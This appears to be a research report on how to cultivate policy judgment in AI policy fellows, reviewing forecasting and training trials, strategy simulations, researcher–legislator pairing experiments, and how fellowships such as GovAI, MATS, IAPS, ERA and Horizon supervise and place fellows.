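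The tournament is good evidence that people can forecast some political events. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), which covers 743 of the forecasters, found that their skill was surprisingly consistent over time. That result applies to events a few months away, and long-term forecasts still have a poor record.

### Training people in government

Tournament volunteers, unlike most officials, had chosen to spend their free time forecasting. Friedman's study covered 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, who answered surveys as part of courses at military colleges. They estimated the chances that statements were true, such as that NATO members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined.

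The officials were far too confident. Statements they rated 90 percent likely to be true were true 57 percent of the time, and those they rated 10 percent likely were true 32 percent of the time. If they had expressed less certainty throughout, 96 percent of them would have scored better. They did about as badly as members of the public whom Friedman recruited online for one of the same surveys. In an experiment, two minutes of training significantly reduced the overconfidence.

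These were quick answers to survey questions, mostly about current facts, and officials take more care over real decisions. Friedman cites an earlier analysis of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, who were too cautious. A mentor shouldn't assume every fellow needs to be less sure.

A trial in Pakistan came closer to measuring policy choices. Chen, Mehmood and Naseer (2022), in *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*, randomly assigned one of two books to deputy ministers, who are senior civil servants there. One was an econometrics textbook on establishing cause and effect, and the other, according to the World Bank's *What happens when you train senior civil servants in econometrics?*, was a self-help book. Each group heard lectures by its book's author and wrote essays. Mehmood (2022) reports that the econometrics group scored 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations higher in exams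 on research methods and public policy, and that its commissioning of randomized trials rose by 300 percent.

So a course can change what officials do as well as what they know. The officials did more of what their textbook recommended, but the trial did not establish that the policies they chose worked better. *Altruism in governance* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2024) reports a later trial in which training junior ministers in the usefulness of empathy made them better at taking another party's perspective in strategic dilemmas. That skill is probably closer to what a negotiator needs.

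British evidence is less directly about decisions. The Evaluation Task Force's *Evaluation Academy Final Evaluation Report* describes a 2025 randomized trial of a course that prepares civil service analysts to teach evaluation methods. The trial measured the analysts' confidence, professional networks and knowledge.

### Simulation as faster practice

A simulation lets people make a decision and see its consequences the same afternoon. The best-known simulation of AI strategy is Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which teams act as the American and Chinese governments and as technology companies. Sessions take four or five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). One of its creators, Ross Gruetzemacher, told Axios that attempts at a much shorter version had not worked.

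Each turn represents two years. Teams decide how to use their resources and may try almost any action, such as offering visas to AI researchers or blockading chip exports. Facilitators and dice determine the results, including that of an American election every second turn. A global stability score starts at 7 out of 10 and has often fallen to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in the journal *Futures*, drew lessons from 43 games. In almost every game, facilitators gave the deploying team the choice to delay deploying AI that rivals or exceeds human intelligence because of imminent safety concerns, but no team did so. In 15 of the games, most players were training to enter the field, according to the preprint by Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024).

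The facilitators' impression, from talking to players during and just after games, was that players became more humble about planning and more open to the possibility of very large changes from AI. The three facilitators had also designed the game and co-wrote the evaluation, which had no comparison group. The evaluation can therefore document what players tended to do, but not whether their judgment improved. CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, a page from the Cambridge research center that helped develop the game, says that publications based on surveys before and after play will follow. Those could show that players changed their minds. To test whether the new beliefs are more accurate, researchers would have to compare players' answers to questions about real events with those of similar people who had not played.

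Players also get their feedback from the designers' model of the world and from one another. American players had trouble switching from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. Most players came from Europe and North America, so a fellow may learn what other Western players imagine China would do. The designers made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, and were surprised when the game's pace proved more accurate. Players had no way to know which parts of the model would turn out to be right.

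AI software that runs exercises could make this kind of practice much cheaper. In cybersecurity, *AgentBnB* (2025) lets one person play through an incident in about an hour, and *CyberAGENTS* (2026) adds an AI guide that gives hints. *AgentBnB* was tested with four volunteers, and both evaluations relied on learners' own reports.

### What a mentor can do

Making written predictions is the practice with the most experimental support. Each week a fellow could write four predictions, each with a probability and a deadline, such as a 30 percent chance that the committee will schedule a hearing on a certain bill by 1 March. The fellow would first look up how often similar bills got a hearing. The mentor could estimate the probability separately before the two compare reasons. The forecasting tournament tested the use of comparable cases and discussion in teams, but it did not test discussion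 in pairs or predictions about committee schedules.

Small numbers of predictions are easy to overinterpret. If a perfectly calibrated fellow makes ten independent predictions at 70 percent, anywhere from five to nine may come true by chance. Gross overconfidence takes fewer predictions to detect than slight overconfidence. Out of 20 predictions at 90 percent, a calibrated fellow would get about 18 right, while someone like the officials in Friedman's study would get 11 or 12.

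In a decision log, a fellow records the options, the choice, the reasons and the expected result before anyone knows the outcome. The mentor can then review the reasoning without relying on memories distorted by knowing the outcome. None of these experiments tested decision logs. We infer that they would help because a single outcome is weak evidence of how good a decision was.

The case for quick memo cycles is also an inference, this time from Kahneman and Klein's second condition. A fellow who writes a one-page memo every week gets far more practice than one who spends three months on a single report. The mentor should comment separately on whether the reader could use the memo and whether its advice was right.

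A mentor can give the fellow only the documents that were available on a certain date in a past case, ask for a recommendation, and then reveal what happened. The cases should include poor proposals that passed and good ones that failed, or the fellow may learn to equate passing with quality. Experiments support using comparable cases, but there is no experimental support for this particular exercise.

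A fellow can also interview the mentor about one incident in detail. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses who recognized life-threatening infections in newborns before blood tests detected them, but at first could not explain how. Researchers asked the nurses about particular incidents and identified a range of warning signs, some of them missing from the medical literature. A training program for new nurses followed. Political cues are less dependable than symptoms, so a mentor's account needs more checking.

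### Forecasting and choosing a policy

Critics can object that forecasting is a small part of policy judgment. Tournament forecasters answer other people's questions about events they don't influence. A fellow may correctly predict that a bill will fail without knowing how to save it or whether it deserves saving. Even Tetlock's long study did not score predictions of what policies would achieve, because people dispute policies' effects even in hindsight.

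Choosing between options also requires forecasts that nobody can fully check. A fellow might estimate that an amendment on AI incidents has a 40 percent chance of passing, but only a 15 percent chance if it includes a duty to report near misses. The sponsor can test only one of these estimates because they have to choose one version.

Choosing a policy still depends on forecasts, even if no one writes them down. The fellow who advises dropping near misses is predicting that the narrower amendment will pass and that Congress may widen it later. Writing the prediction down lets others criticize it. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) therefore presents tournaments as a way to improve debate as well as accuracy.

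This reply justifies an hour of training and a habit of written predictions, which take little time. Choosing fellows or mentors by their Brier scores would need more evidence, because none of these experiments measured whether good forecasters get better policies adopted.

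## Trials and schemes that pair researchers with policy practitioners

A randomized trial in the US Congress tested how a program that brings researchers and congressional staff together affects bills and the people involved, and it measured an effect on legislation. The trial covered child and family policy, and no comparable trial seems to exist for AI.

### The trial in Congress

The Research-to-Policy Collaboration, run from Pennsylvania State University, matches congressional offices with researchers. Crowley, Scott and colleagues (2021), in *Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, tested the program from early 2019 with 96 offices and 226 researchers. They randomly assigned each office to the program or to a control group that received publicly available research summaries. Separately, they assigned each researcher to the program or to a standard set of training materials.

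A program employee, called a policy associate, first interviewed congressional staff about what their office hoped to achieve that session. The program then found researchers with relevant expertise and trained them in how Congress works, how to present research and what counts as lobbying, which the program forbids. Next, the associate brought a small team of researchers to meet the staffer. The office could then ask for a fact sheet, a briefing, testimony at a hearing or comments on a draft bill.

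In the six months after the program began, the 96 offices introduced 2,029 pieces of legislation. Of these, 405 concerned children and families, and 108 of those contained language about research evidence. About 23 percent more offices in the program than in the control group introduced a child and family bill with such language, and about 21 percent fewer introduced one without it. These percentages compare numbers of offices, not bills. Offices in the two groups were equally likely to introduce a child and family bill of any kind.

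Staff in the program offices also rated research 7 percent more valuable for understanding issues, but no more valuable for directly shaping policy or for defending and attacking existing proposals. Researchers in the program learned more about lobbying rules and came to see more benefit for their own work. Their contact with policymakers stayed roughly steady, while it fell in the control group.

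The trial's main weakness is its measure of evidence use, which counted bills that merely called for a study as well as bills that cited one. Nobody assessed whether the bills used the evidence correctly or would do any good. In an article for Issues in Science and Technology, *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together*, Crowley and Scott report that federal behavioral health bills citing scientific evidence were over three times more likely to become law. But sponsors with experienced staff may be better at both citing evidence and passing bills. Another weakness is that the program's developers ran the trial.

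### Meetings without lasting relationships

The designers hoped that researchers and staffers would stay in touch after the first meeting. To find out whether they did, Guillot-Wright and Oliver (2022) interviewed 17 policymakers, 23 researchers and 5 program employees, and observed 24 of the meetings, for *Improving the influence of evidence in policy creation*. Policymakers and researchers generally liked the program, but Guillot-Wright and Oliver found no evidence that they formed long-term relationships with each other. One researcher wondered whether the work "disappears into the ether of the Hill", and several staffers found it confusing to meet so many researchers at once.

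The program's employees formed the relationships instead. They scheduled the meetings, sent the follow-up emails and passed documents between the two sides, so staffers came to see them as the people to ask. The employees also got better at choosing evidence and presenting it to congressional offices. This is probably the most useful finding for mentorship, because these go-betweens were the ones who practiced dealing with Congress every week. A newcomer might learn more policy judgment from a year as a policy associate than from attending one meeting as the expert.

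Guillot-Wright and Oliver also concluded that staffers' attitudes to evidence had not changed, which conflicts with the trial's survey. A difference of 7 percent could easily go undetected in interviews with 17 people, so both results may be right, but the effect on attitudes was small at best. Scott, Crowley and colleagues (2024), in *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact*, call the interview study independent. Guillot-Wright and Oliver had no part in running the program, but they co-wrote the trial paper.

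The program is cheap, at about $1,600 per congressional office, and typically takes each researcher about six hours, according to Scott and Crowley's paper, which bases these figures on an earlier pilot with ten offices. Researchers can answer a question from Congress in that time, but they get little apprenticeship.

### State legislatures

A Texas group was the first to adapt the program without its developers in charge. *Bridging Public Health Research and State-Level Policy* (Hoelscher, van den Berg and colleagues, 2024) describes how the group matched 45 researchers with 21 legislative offices. The Texas legislature meets for only 140 days every two years, which left little time for meetings or joint planning. The paper reports surveys from before the matching and has no control group, so it shows only that the program can operate at the state level.

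A randomized trial in 30 state legislatures, focused on preventing substance misuse, should provide more evidence. Penn State Prevention Research Center's *Building the Science of Evidence-Informed Prevention Policy* describes a plan to give the program to 15 legislatures and compare them with 15 others. BiotechHunter's copy of the trial's registration, *Testing Strategies to Improve Substance Misuse Prevention Research Use*, gives a planned completion date of 31 March 2027.

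Results exist for the simpler method of emailing short research summaries to legislators. Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023), in *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, randomly assigned 3,034 state legislators to receive up to 75 such emails during the pandemic and compared them with 1,016 who received none. Those who received the emails published 24 percent more social media posts that used research language about COVID-19. Legislators could reply to the researcher who had written the summary, but probably few formed a working relationship that way. If emails alone can change how legislators write, research language in a bill is weak evidence that its drafters have learned to weigh research.

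### The Royal Society scheme

The Royal Society's scheme in Britain comes closer to true pairing, since each scientist shadows a single partner during the week in Westminster. About 250 scientists apply each year for 30 places, according to Plymouth Marine Laboratory's *From lab to lawmaking* (2023). The week also includes workshops, and in 2025 it included policy simulations, according to the Government Office for Science's *Applications open for 2026 Royal Society Pairing Scheme* (2025). Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons committee on science, innovation and technology, was one of the hosts in 2026.

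The scheme is 25 years old but appears to have no published evaluation. Participants' accounts are positive. Conzatti (2026), in *Building bridges between researchers and Westminster*, called it one of the most valuable experiences of an early research career, and wrote that policymaking demands a clarity and brevity that researchers don't always learn. But successful applicants writing on an employer's website are unlikely to criticise the scheme harshly. The title of an early critique, *The scientist as political tourist* (Smith, 2012), points to an obvious worry. Researchers can see how busy a minister's office is in a week, but they don't have time to make a recommendation and find out what became of it.

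Oliver, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *What works to promote research-policy engagement?*, found that most such initiatives were poorly described and poorly evaluated, and warned that they could waste participants' time. The most comparable British evaluation, UKRI's *Stepping up*, reports good professional development for fellows, but it covers researchers who go to work with a policy organization, a much larger commitment.

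### Programs for AI policy

The best-known American programs on AI, such as Stanford's boot camp for congressional staff, mainly have technical experts teach policy staff. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* describes two programs run by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. One trains mid-career staff from Congress and the administration, and the other offers senior policymakers dinners, expert sessions and trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. Participants leave better able to question what they are told, but the programs don't set out to teach AI researchers how a congressional committee works.

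The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organization in Washington, puts more emphasis on written proposals. Its *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier*, published on 26 October 2026, announced a cohort for the AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship, chosen from 3,700 applicants. The fellows are to develop detailed policies on subjects such as government evaluation of advanced models and stronger protections against biological threats. The cohort began only in the summer of 2026, so it is too early to know whether anyone will adopt its proposals.

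Machine learning researchers have other part-time ways to learn from practitioners while keeping their research jobs. In *Position*, Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) suggest joining advisory panels or committees that write technical standards, and responding to government requests for comment. Each lets researchers see how officials and lawyers react to a technical argument, but is less likely to provide the individual feedback that a mentor would give.

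### What each partner can correct

The argument for mutual mentoring, in which researcher and practitioner teach each other, is that each makes mistakes only the other is likely to notice.

In 2024, Reuel and colleagues collected examples of practitioners' mistakes by comparing AI rules in the European Union, the United States and China with the tools then available. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but for many risks no such evaluation existed. Part of the survey is now out of date, because President Trump revoked one of its main American documents, an executive order of President Biden's, in January 2025. The underlying problem predates these rules. Engineers at the US aviation regulator did not fully understand the Boeing 737 MAX software later implicated in two crashes,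 and the regulator wrongly classed it as low-risk.

Researchers may make different mistakes, such as answering a question no official is asking or proposing a duty no agency has the power to enforce. *Facilitating collaboration between public health researchers and policymakers*, a 2026 review, found that studies were more relevant and feasible when policymakers took part from the design stage. Such involvement seems rare. In the Texas survey, legislators rated how often they helped researchers choose priorities at 2.33 on a scale from 1 to 5, the lowest score for any kind of contact with researchers.

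Much of the useful correction that researchers give policymakers may be informal. *Enablers and barriers for policymaker engagement in health research*, a 2025 review, quotes a policymaker who would phone a researcher to check a claim and might hear "Be careful". A staffer can make that call only to someone they already know. This is a reason to value lasting relationships, even though the trial in Congress found effects without them.

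This evidence supports exchange between the professions in general, but none of the studies tested whether a researcher and a practitioner who mentor each other develop better judgment than two people who each learn from a senior colleague in their own field.

### Time, deadlines and employers

The two partners rarely have equal time. Staffers attend meetings as part of their job, while researchers usually volunteer. Universities often ignore policy work when they decide on promotions. In the congressional program, one researcher got seven days' notice of a trip to Washington, and staffers sometimes forgot meetings or canceled them at the last minute.

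Scott, Crowley and colleagues ran 23 small experiments to get researchers in the program more involved. Reminding researchers of the benefits did not help, and they disliked the digital badges the program awarded for participation. They were more positive about a formal award they could list on a CV.

Academic research typically takes years, while a policymaker may have weeks or months to act, according to *Strategies for effective dissemination of research to United States policymakers*. New findings can also arrive faster than lawmakers can draft bills, according to a CT Mirror article (2026) on the Connecticut legislature, which is a particular danger in AI. A researcher may therefore need to answer a policymaker within days using what is known, then warn the office months later that the answer has changed.

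The hardest problem for AI pairing schemes is that many of the best-informed technical partners work for companies that the rules would affect. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation gave Transformer the example of Nvidia, which has plenty of experts on chips and a commercial interest in the rules on selling them. Such a partner can mislead a staffer without lying. They may sincerely think a costly test is pointless, and the staffer cannot tell whether that view comes from the partner's expertise or their employer's interests.

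Excluding everyone with company ties from a pairing scheme would remove much of the expertise. The scheme could instead require partners to disclose their employer, shares and funding, and have someone without those ties check any advice that would save the employer money. Congress could also rely more on its own experts. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, has expanded its science and technology team from 49 people to more than 100 since 2019.

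### A constructed exchange

In the following invented exchange, a lawyer for a congressional committee is drafting a bill with a university researcher who tests AI models. Their first draft reads, "Developers shall test their models for dangerous capabilities."

The lawyer sees that nobody could enforce this requirement, because a company could ask its model one question and claim to have complied. The text has to specify which models and capabilities it covers, when the test must happen and who receives the results.

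The researcher suggests starting with finding and exploiting software flaws, a capability that people already know how to measure. The bill could name a well-known benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) and require companies to report their scores. The lawyer objects that Congress might take years to amend the law, and by then every new model may solve every task. They agree that a federal standards institute should publish the test and update it.

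The lawyer now considers the text finished, but the researcher explains that the same model can get very different scores depending on how people test it. A model's safeguards may make it refuse tasks that it is able to do, and attackers may later get around those safeguards. The number of attempts matters as well. If a model succeeds at a task one time in five, a single attempt has an 80 percent chance of missing that ability. With ten independent attempts, the chance of missing it falls to 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. The second draft takes this into account:

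> At least 30 days before first offering a covered model to the public, a developer must (1) test the model's ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities, using the protocol that the Institute most recently published; (2) attempt each task in the protocol at least ten times, with the model's safeguards switched off; and (3) report to the Institute the share of tasks that the model completed at least once, with the date, settings and result of every attempt.

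An inspector can check each of these duties against the company's records. The researcher asks the lawyer not to describe the report as proof of safety, because a low score shows only that these tests did not bring out the ability.

The lawyer then finds two gaps in the bill. It needs a default test in case the institute never publishes a protocol, and it doesn't say what happens when a score is high. The researcher can explain what a given score implies about the model, but the committee has to decide how much risk to accept.

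The third gap the researcher finds is that a company's own staff could use the model for months before the public release without ever testing it. Extending the duty to internal use would fix that, but the lawyer expects it to lose the bill two votes in committee.

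## Program documents on supervision in research fellowships

Research fellowships usually last ten to twelve weeks, which is long enough for a supervisor to read several drafts of a fellow's work. Programs' application pages and job advertisements contain little about how supervisors should comment on drafts, but they show how each program chooses supervisors and divides fellows' time.

### Twelve weeks at GovAI

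Before a London cohort arrives, research managers at GovAI collect project ideas from staff and outside contacts and match each fellow with a supervisor.

GovAI gives fellows on the research track two weeks to settle on a project, and they choose their own topic. The supervisor advises on the proposal, and research managers and other staff help decide the form of the output. Fellows are paired with a supervisor before they choose a topic, so a fellow who changes direction in the second week may end up with a supervisor who knows little about the new topic.

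According to GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track*, research fellows have separate weekly meetings with their supervisor and the research manager. GovAI also runs weekly subject-matter seminars, skills workshops and question-and-answer sessions with outside experts.

In work-in-progress meetings, fellows comment on one another's unfinished work. Some fellows may learn the most about government in these meetings, because GovAI's cohorts have included senior officials, who may know better than a research supervisor how a ministry would respond to a proposal.

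### Selection

Applicants to the London fellowship for winter 2027 submitted a written application, and those GovAI selected took a 20-minute automated test of abstract reasoning. The next rounds were a paid work test, then an interview and reference checks.

GovAI's acceptance rates imply more applications than its total of nearly 20,000 a year. London takes two cohorts a year of 40 to 50 people each, so its rate of 0.5 percent implies 16,000 to 20,000 applications. GovAI also describes two Washington cohorts of about 20 people each, which implies another 20,000 applications at a rate of 0.2 percent. GovAI may count people who apply in both cities only once, or the rates may come from different rounds.

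GovAI lists judgment among its selection criteria. For research applicants, it defines judgment as the ability to prioritize between research directions, with good intuitions about which are feasible. This is closer to research taste than to policy judgment. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026* extends the definition to policy directions.

### Supervisor and research manager in practice

GovAI gives supervisors "primary responsibility" for feedback on fellows' work, but it also expects research managers to comment on research plans and outputs.

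GovAI advertised the London job twice in 2026. The earlier advertisement, *Research Manager (Talent Development Team)*, gave each manager around 15 fellows and expected the strongest candidates to know AI governance already. By September, the number of fellows was 10 to 15, and GovAI had dropped that expectation and added a preference for experience in hosting events. A manager without a policy background can still tell a fellow that a draft is late or hard to follow, but may not notice that the draft gives an agency a duty the agency has no power to carry out.

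*About my Job* is a personal account by someone who managed research in London in 2025 for MATS, a large AI safety fellowship based mainly in Berkeley. The manager met each fellow weekly for about 30 minutes to review progress, set goals and prepare questions for the fellow's mentor (MATS's term for a supervisor). The manager spent roughly another hour per fellow on follow-up, such as commenting on drafts and job applications. The manager found that they often didn't need a deep technical understanding of a project, since general questions about priorities and uncertainties could help. They also warned that too much support and too little criticism early on can send a fellow down an unproductive path.

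At that rate, a GovAI manager with 10 to 15 fellows would spend 15 to 23 hours a week on them and have the rest of the week for seminars, events and choosing the next cohort. For the summer 2026 cohort, GovAI planned work tests in January and interviews in February, while the winter fellows were in the office. Some fellows may therefore get little more than a progress check. The MATS manager says the relationship was sometimes no more than that.

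### Research, applied and Washington editions

GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2025* offered only research projects. GovAI has since added an applied track in London for people heading for jobs that are not mainly research. Past applied fellows have organized events, designed a training program for policymakers and written memos for live policy debates, according to GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track*.

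GovAI directs people to the research track if they want to take research to policymakers, because its researchers "do their own policy engagement". The applied track is also for future event organizers, fundraisers and communications staff, who may never need to decide which policy to support, so it is not simply the place to learn policy judgment.

GovAI has changed how applied fellows get their projects. In *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track*, GovAI invited them to propose their own, provided they could explain how the project would help their career. For winter 2027, GovAI and partner organizations, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, pitch the projects. But the September job advertisement still described all fellows as working on projects of their choice, so applicants may want to check the latest description of their track.

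The Washington edition consists only of research projects. GovAI recruits fellows from both political parties and prefers research managers who have built a network in the city, usually by working there for at least a year. In summer 2026 the fellowship paid $21,000 and required the right to work in the United States. It was open to part-time arrangements for government staffers and think tank researchers, so a staffer could stay in their job and try out a supervisor's advice at work the same week.

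### Four other programs

MATS mainly trains technical researchers but has a policy and governance track. Mentors lead separate "streams", each with its own subject and working habits, and people apply to particular streams. According to its *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, expects to take up to 45 fellows. They all spend the first two weeks together in Washington, then work there, in London or remotely.

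ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, England, plans to take 30 to 35 people, including technical researchers, in winter 2027, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) runs summer fellowships mainly for people with legal training.

| Program | Length | Contact with the expert | Choice of project | Source of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI, London research track | 12 weeks | Weekly meeting | Fellow's own | Staff and outside network |
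| MATS, policy and governance track | 10 weeks | Typically 1–2 hours a week, depending on the stream | Within the mentor's area, sometimes from a list | Mostly other organizations |
| IAPS | 12 weeks | Weekly meeting | Usually part of the supervisor's work | Staff and outside network |
| ERA | 10 weeks | Weekly call of an hour | Fellow's own, refined with staff | Other organizations |
| LawAI, Legal Frontiers | 10 weeks | Assigned mentor and regular team meetings | Fellow's own or a staff project | Staff and affiliates |

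Even with two hours of meetings a week, a full-time fellow spends about 95 percent of working hours without the mentor. At ERA, ten weekly calls add up to about ten hours.

More than half of the last IAPS cohort extended their fellowship by 4 to 12 weeks. *Applying to MATS*, which describes an earlier version of the program with a 12-week main phase, reports that about 75 percent of MATS fellows continued for another 6 to 12 months. These rates suggest that ten or twelve weeks is often too short to finish a project, though fellows may also stay because they enjoy the work or haven't found a job.

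### Whose project it is

Choosing their own project gives fellows practice in the central skill of research taste. They also learn early whether they can turn a broad worry about AI into an answerable question. But at GovAI, choosing takes up a sixth of the fellowship, and fellows may pick a question that no official needs answered.

IAPS has moved away from independent projects. Its summer 2026 announcement, copied in Effective Altruism New Zealand's *AI Policy Fellowship*, offered fellows an independent project. For spring 2027, IAPS normally places fellows in their supervisor's existing work and allows only a limited number of independent projects. It argues that this gives fellows a fuller experience of policy work and lets them contribute to projects with real impact. Supervisors also have a reason to read fellows' drafts closely, since their own work depends on them. But fellows get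 less practice in deciding what is worth doing, and a busy supervisor may give them whatever tasks are most convenient.

Some MATS mentors share the choice of project with their fellows. Banerjee, an IAPS researcher, set out two possible projects and was also open to one proposed by the fellow. One of Banerjee's two projects is about how Congress could use AI to oversee government agencies that use AI themselves. The fellow would first interview people who do oversight now, such as committee staff, with introductions from the mentor, then write a report proposing reforms and discuss the ideas with people who have a stake in them. In another stream, the mentors want fellows to arrive with a starting point the fellows believe in, but the mentors must approve the project before it goes ahead.

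The interviews in Banerjee's project could teach a fellow how an institution really makes decisions, which a project based on published documents would not. If several committee staffers object to the same recommendation, the fellow also finds out within weeks.

### Staff and outside supervisors

A program that uses only its own staff as supervisors can supervise research only in areas those staff know. LawAI acknowledges this limit and tells fellows who want to do technical research to find their own qualified technical supervisor. This protects the quality of supervision, but newcomers may not know whom to ask.

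ERA recruits outside mentors from universities, government, think tanks and AI companies. Its research managers match them to fellows after discussing each fellow's background, goals and first ideas, which makes a mismatch of expertise less likely than pairing people before they have a topic. But the mentors have other jobs, and fellows may speak to them only once a week. Mentors who work for AI companies may also share their employer's view of regulation.

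In-house research managers can make up for some of this distance. At ERA, they are active researchers, many of whom have been or may become mentors, and they comment on research within their expertise. According to MATS's *Research Manager* (2026), managers with a strong policy background can work from Washington, where some of the governance mentors are.

At IAPS, mentors have the final say on whether to work with a fellow. This makes them more likely to be committed, but a promising applicant with an unusual background may not find a mentor.

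Some people supervise in more than one program. Onni Aarne of IAPS and Mauricio Baker of the think tank RAND were featured mentors for the 2026 IAPS cohort and also mentored at MATS. Adding up the programs' mentor lists would therefore overstate the number of mentors. GovAI's *Talent Program Manager* names research supervisors among the experienced people the field needs most.

### One supervisor or two

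Most of these programs give each fellow one subject expert and one coach. This saves the expert's time for questions only an expert can answer and gives the fellow someone else to turn to when the relationship with the expert goes badly. Having that alternative matters at MATS because the mentor's endorsement counts toward an extension. However, the coach and the expert can give conflicting advice, for example when the coach wants a finished draft by Friday and the expert wants another month of reading.

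Fellows less often have two subject experts as mentors. In one MATS stream, on how people might gradually lose economic power to AI, fellows meet each of their two mentors for 30 minutes every week and produce something for them to comment on. RAND's general summer program, which is not specific to AI, also sometimes assigns two mentors. For example, RAND assigned a doctoral student in astronomy to two of its researchers on an Air Force project (RAND, 2026).

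A second expert can catch errors the first misses and keep the project going when the first is away. But splitting an hour between two people leaves each less time to understand the project, and either may assume the other has checked the details. A fellow writing for government would probably gain most from one researcher and one former official, since they would notice different faults in the same memo. None of these programs promises that combination, although ERA sometimes arranges extra advisers for projects that span several fields.

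### Papers and memos

An academic paper has to explain its methods and evidence well enough for strangers to check them, and it helps the fellow when applying for research jobs later. But journal review often takes longer than the fellowship, so the fellow may get the reviewers' criticism after the supervisor has moved on. ERA asks mentors to advise on where and when to publish, but its fellows can also submit a policy brief or a working paper.

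A memo takes less time than a report, so a fellow can write several and improve between them. The MATS stream that expects new work every week gives fellows up to ten rounds of comments, which is closer than a single report to the repeated practice Kahneman and Klein thought necessary for expertise. However, a short text can hide weak evidence, and memos often go to one office and stay unpublished, which makes them hard to show to the next employer.

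One MATS stream on technical governance meets as a group two or three times a week. According to MATS, the stream's fellows are expected to write a technical paper and then spend "a lot of time and effort" explaining it to the people who need it. In LawAI's fellowship on EU law, the team's priorities influence both the topic and the kind of output, and LawAI warns that these priorities may change. A fellow there may have to drop a good question because regulators have moved on, as policy staff often do.

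### What fellows produced

GovAI publishes a summary of each cohort's projects. Its *Summer Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* and *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) both report that some fellows worked in areas entirely new to them while others extended earlier work. GovAI wrote these summaries to celebrate the fellows, so the announcements can't establish how much a supervisor improved a project. A fellow who extends earlier work may also need much less help than one who starts in a new area.

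Fellows' projects vary widely. One GovAI winter fellow studied how people in Chinese online media discuss Western essays on transformative AI, according to IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows*. ERA's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows* lists a doctoral student in applied physics who worked on safety frameworks for future AI companies. IAPS fellows have written a report on protecting AI systems from tampering and a commentary on the international network of AI safety institutes. Another IAPS fellow, the former senior US Army official Yvette Bourcicot, worked on putting state AI safety laws into practice, and may have had more to learn from a supervisor about AI than about government.

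Some fellows pass through more than one program. The GovAI fellow who studied Chinese media later went to IAPS, and Severin Field went there after completing MATS. When one of these fellows writes a good report, it is hard to tell which supervisor deserves the credit.

MATS has better information on the quality of supervision than it publishes. MATS's *(Senior) Program Manager, Mentor Selection* (2026) describes how the program evaluates returning mentors using fellows' ratings, research and career outcomes, and the mentor's engagement. An older public summary, *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, reports that fellows rated mentorship 8.1 out of 10 on average and that 38 percent considered it the most valuable part of the program. MATS was then still planning to support more governance mentors, so these ratings are weak evidence about mentorship in policy work. Comparing mentors by their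 fellows' later success would be misleading where mentors help choose their fellows, because the best-known mentors probably attract the strongest applicants.

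## Law and office rules for fellows placed in government

In a placement fellowship, the host office directs the fellow's work, while the program usually pays for it. Ethics rules and conflict-of-interest laws limit what the office may assign, so that private organizations cannot pay for public work and then benefit from it.

### From application to first day

Applications for Horizon's 2027 cohort closed on 30 August 2026. According to Binghamton University's copy of the announcement, selection involves written questions, interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test, and Horizon planned to make most offers by the end of November. Training covers how the federal government works, memo writing and policy analysis. It ends with a weekend in Washington, where fellows meet dozens of technology policy experts.

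Applicants choose a track for Congress, the executive branch or think tanks. During matching, fellows decide which offices to approach, and Horizon makes introductions, comments on applications and helps them prepare for interviews. Most fellows receive more than one offer. This is their best chance to choose a mentor, because they can ask each office who would read their drafts and how often.

Most placements begin in the summer, nearly a year after the application deadline, which is too late for an agency that needs help with an AI rule this month. Horizon's separate AI Rapid Response Fellowship sends people who already have government or policy experience to executive branch offices as soon as possible.

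Published figures on Horizon's pay differ mainly because they describe different cohorts. Grantable, a website that lists funding opportunities, gives the 2026 terms, which were $113,000 for fellows and $75,000 for junior fellows. The 2027 figures are $130,000 and $78,000. Horizon has also added a senior level, typically for people with at least 12 years of experience. In July 2026, Horizon advertised one to two years of funding. A first term lasts six months for junior fellows and twelve months for other fellows, which matches the advertised range if every fellow renews once. According to Horizon, the 2026 cohort of 35 was its largest so far.

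TechCongress brings its fellows to Washington before they have a host office. TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources* describes three weeks of orientation, with workshops on floor procedure, committees and oversight letters, and visits to universities, civil society groups and technology companies. Fellows then spend three weeks meeting offices and choosing one. The program has placed 95 fellows since it began.

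The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has run fellowships since 1973 and works with more than 30 partner organizations, many of them scientific societies. *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*, an investigation by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), explains that AAAS helps its partners' fellows find a congressional office but neither selects nor pays them. A fellow may therefore be paid by a society, placed by AAAS and directed by a congressional office.

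| | Horizon, 2027 | TechCongress, 2027 | AAAS partner societies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 6 or 12 months, with a possible second term | About 10 months for early-career fellows and 12 for senior fellows, plus short optional extensions | Usually a year |
| Annual pay | $78,000, $130,000 or more than $190,000, plus a $17,000 stipend for benefits | $78,000 or $100,600, plus up to $425 a month for health care | Set by each society |
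| Training | Ten weeks, part-time and remote | Three weeks in Washington | Orientation, with a half-day session on ethics |
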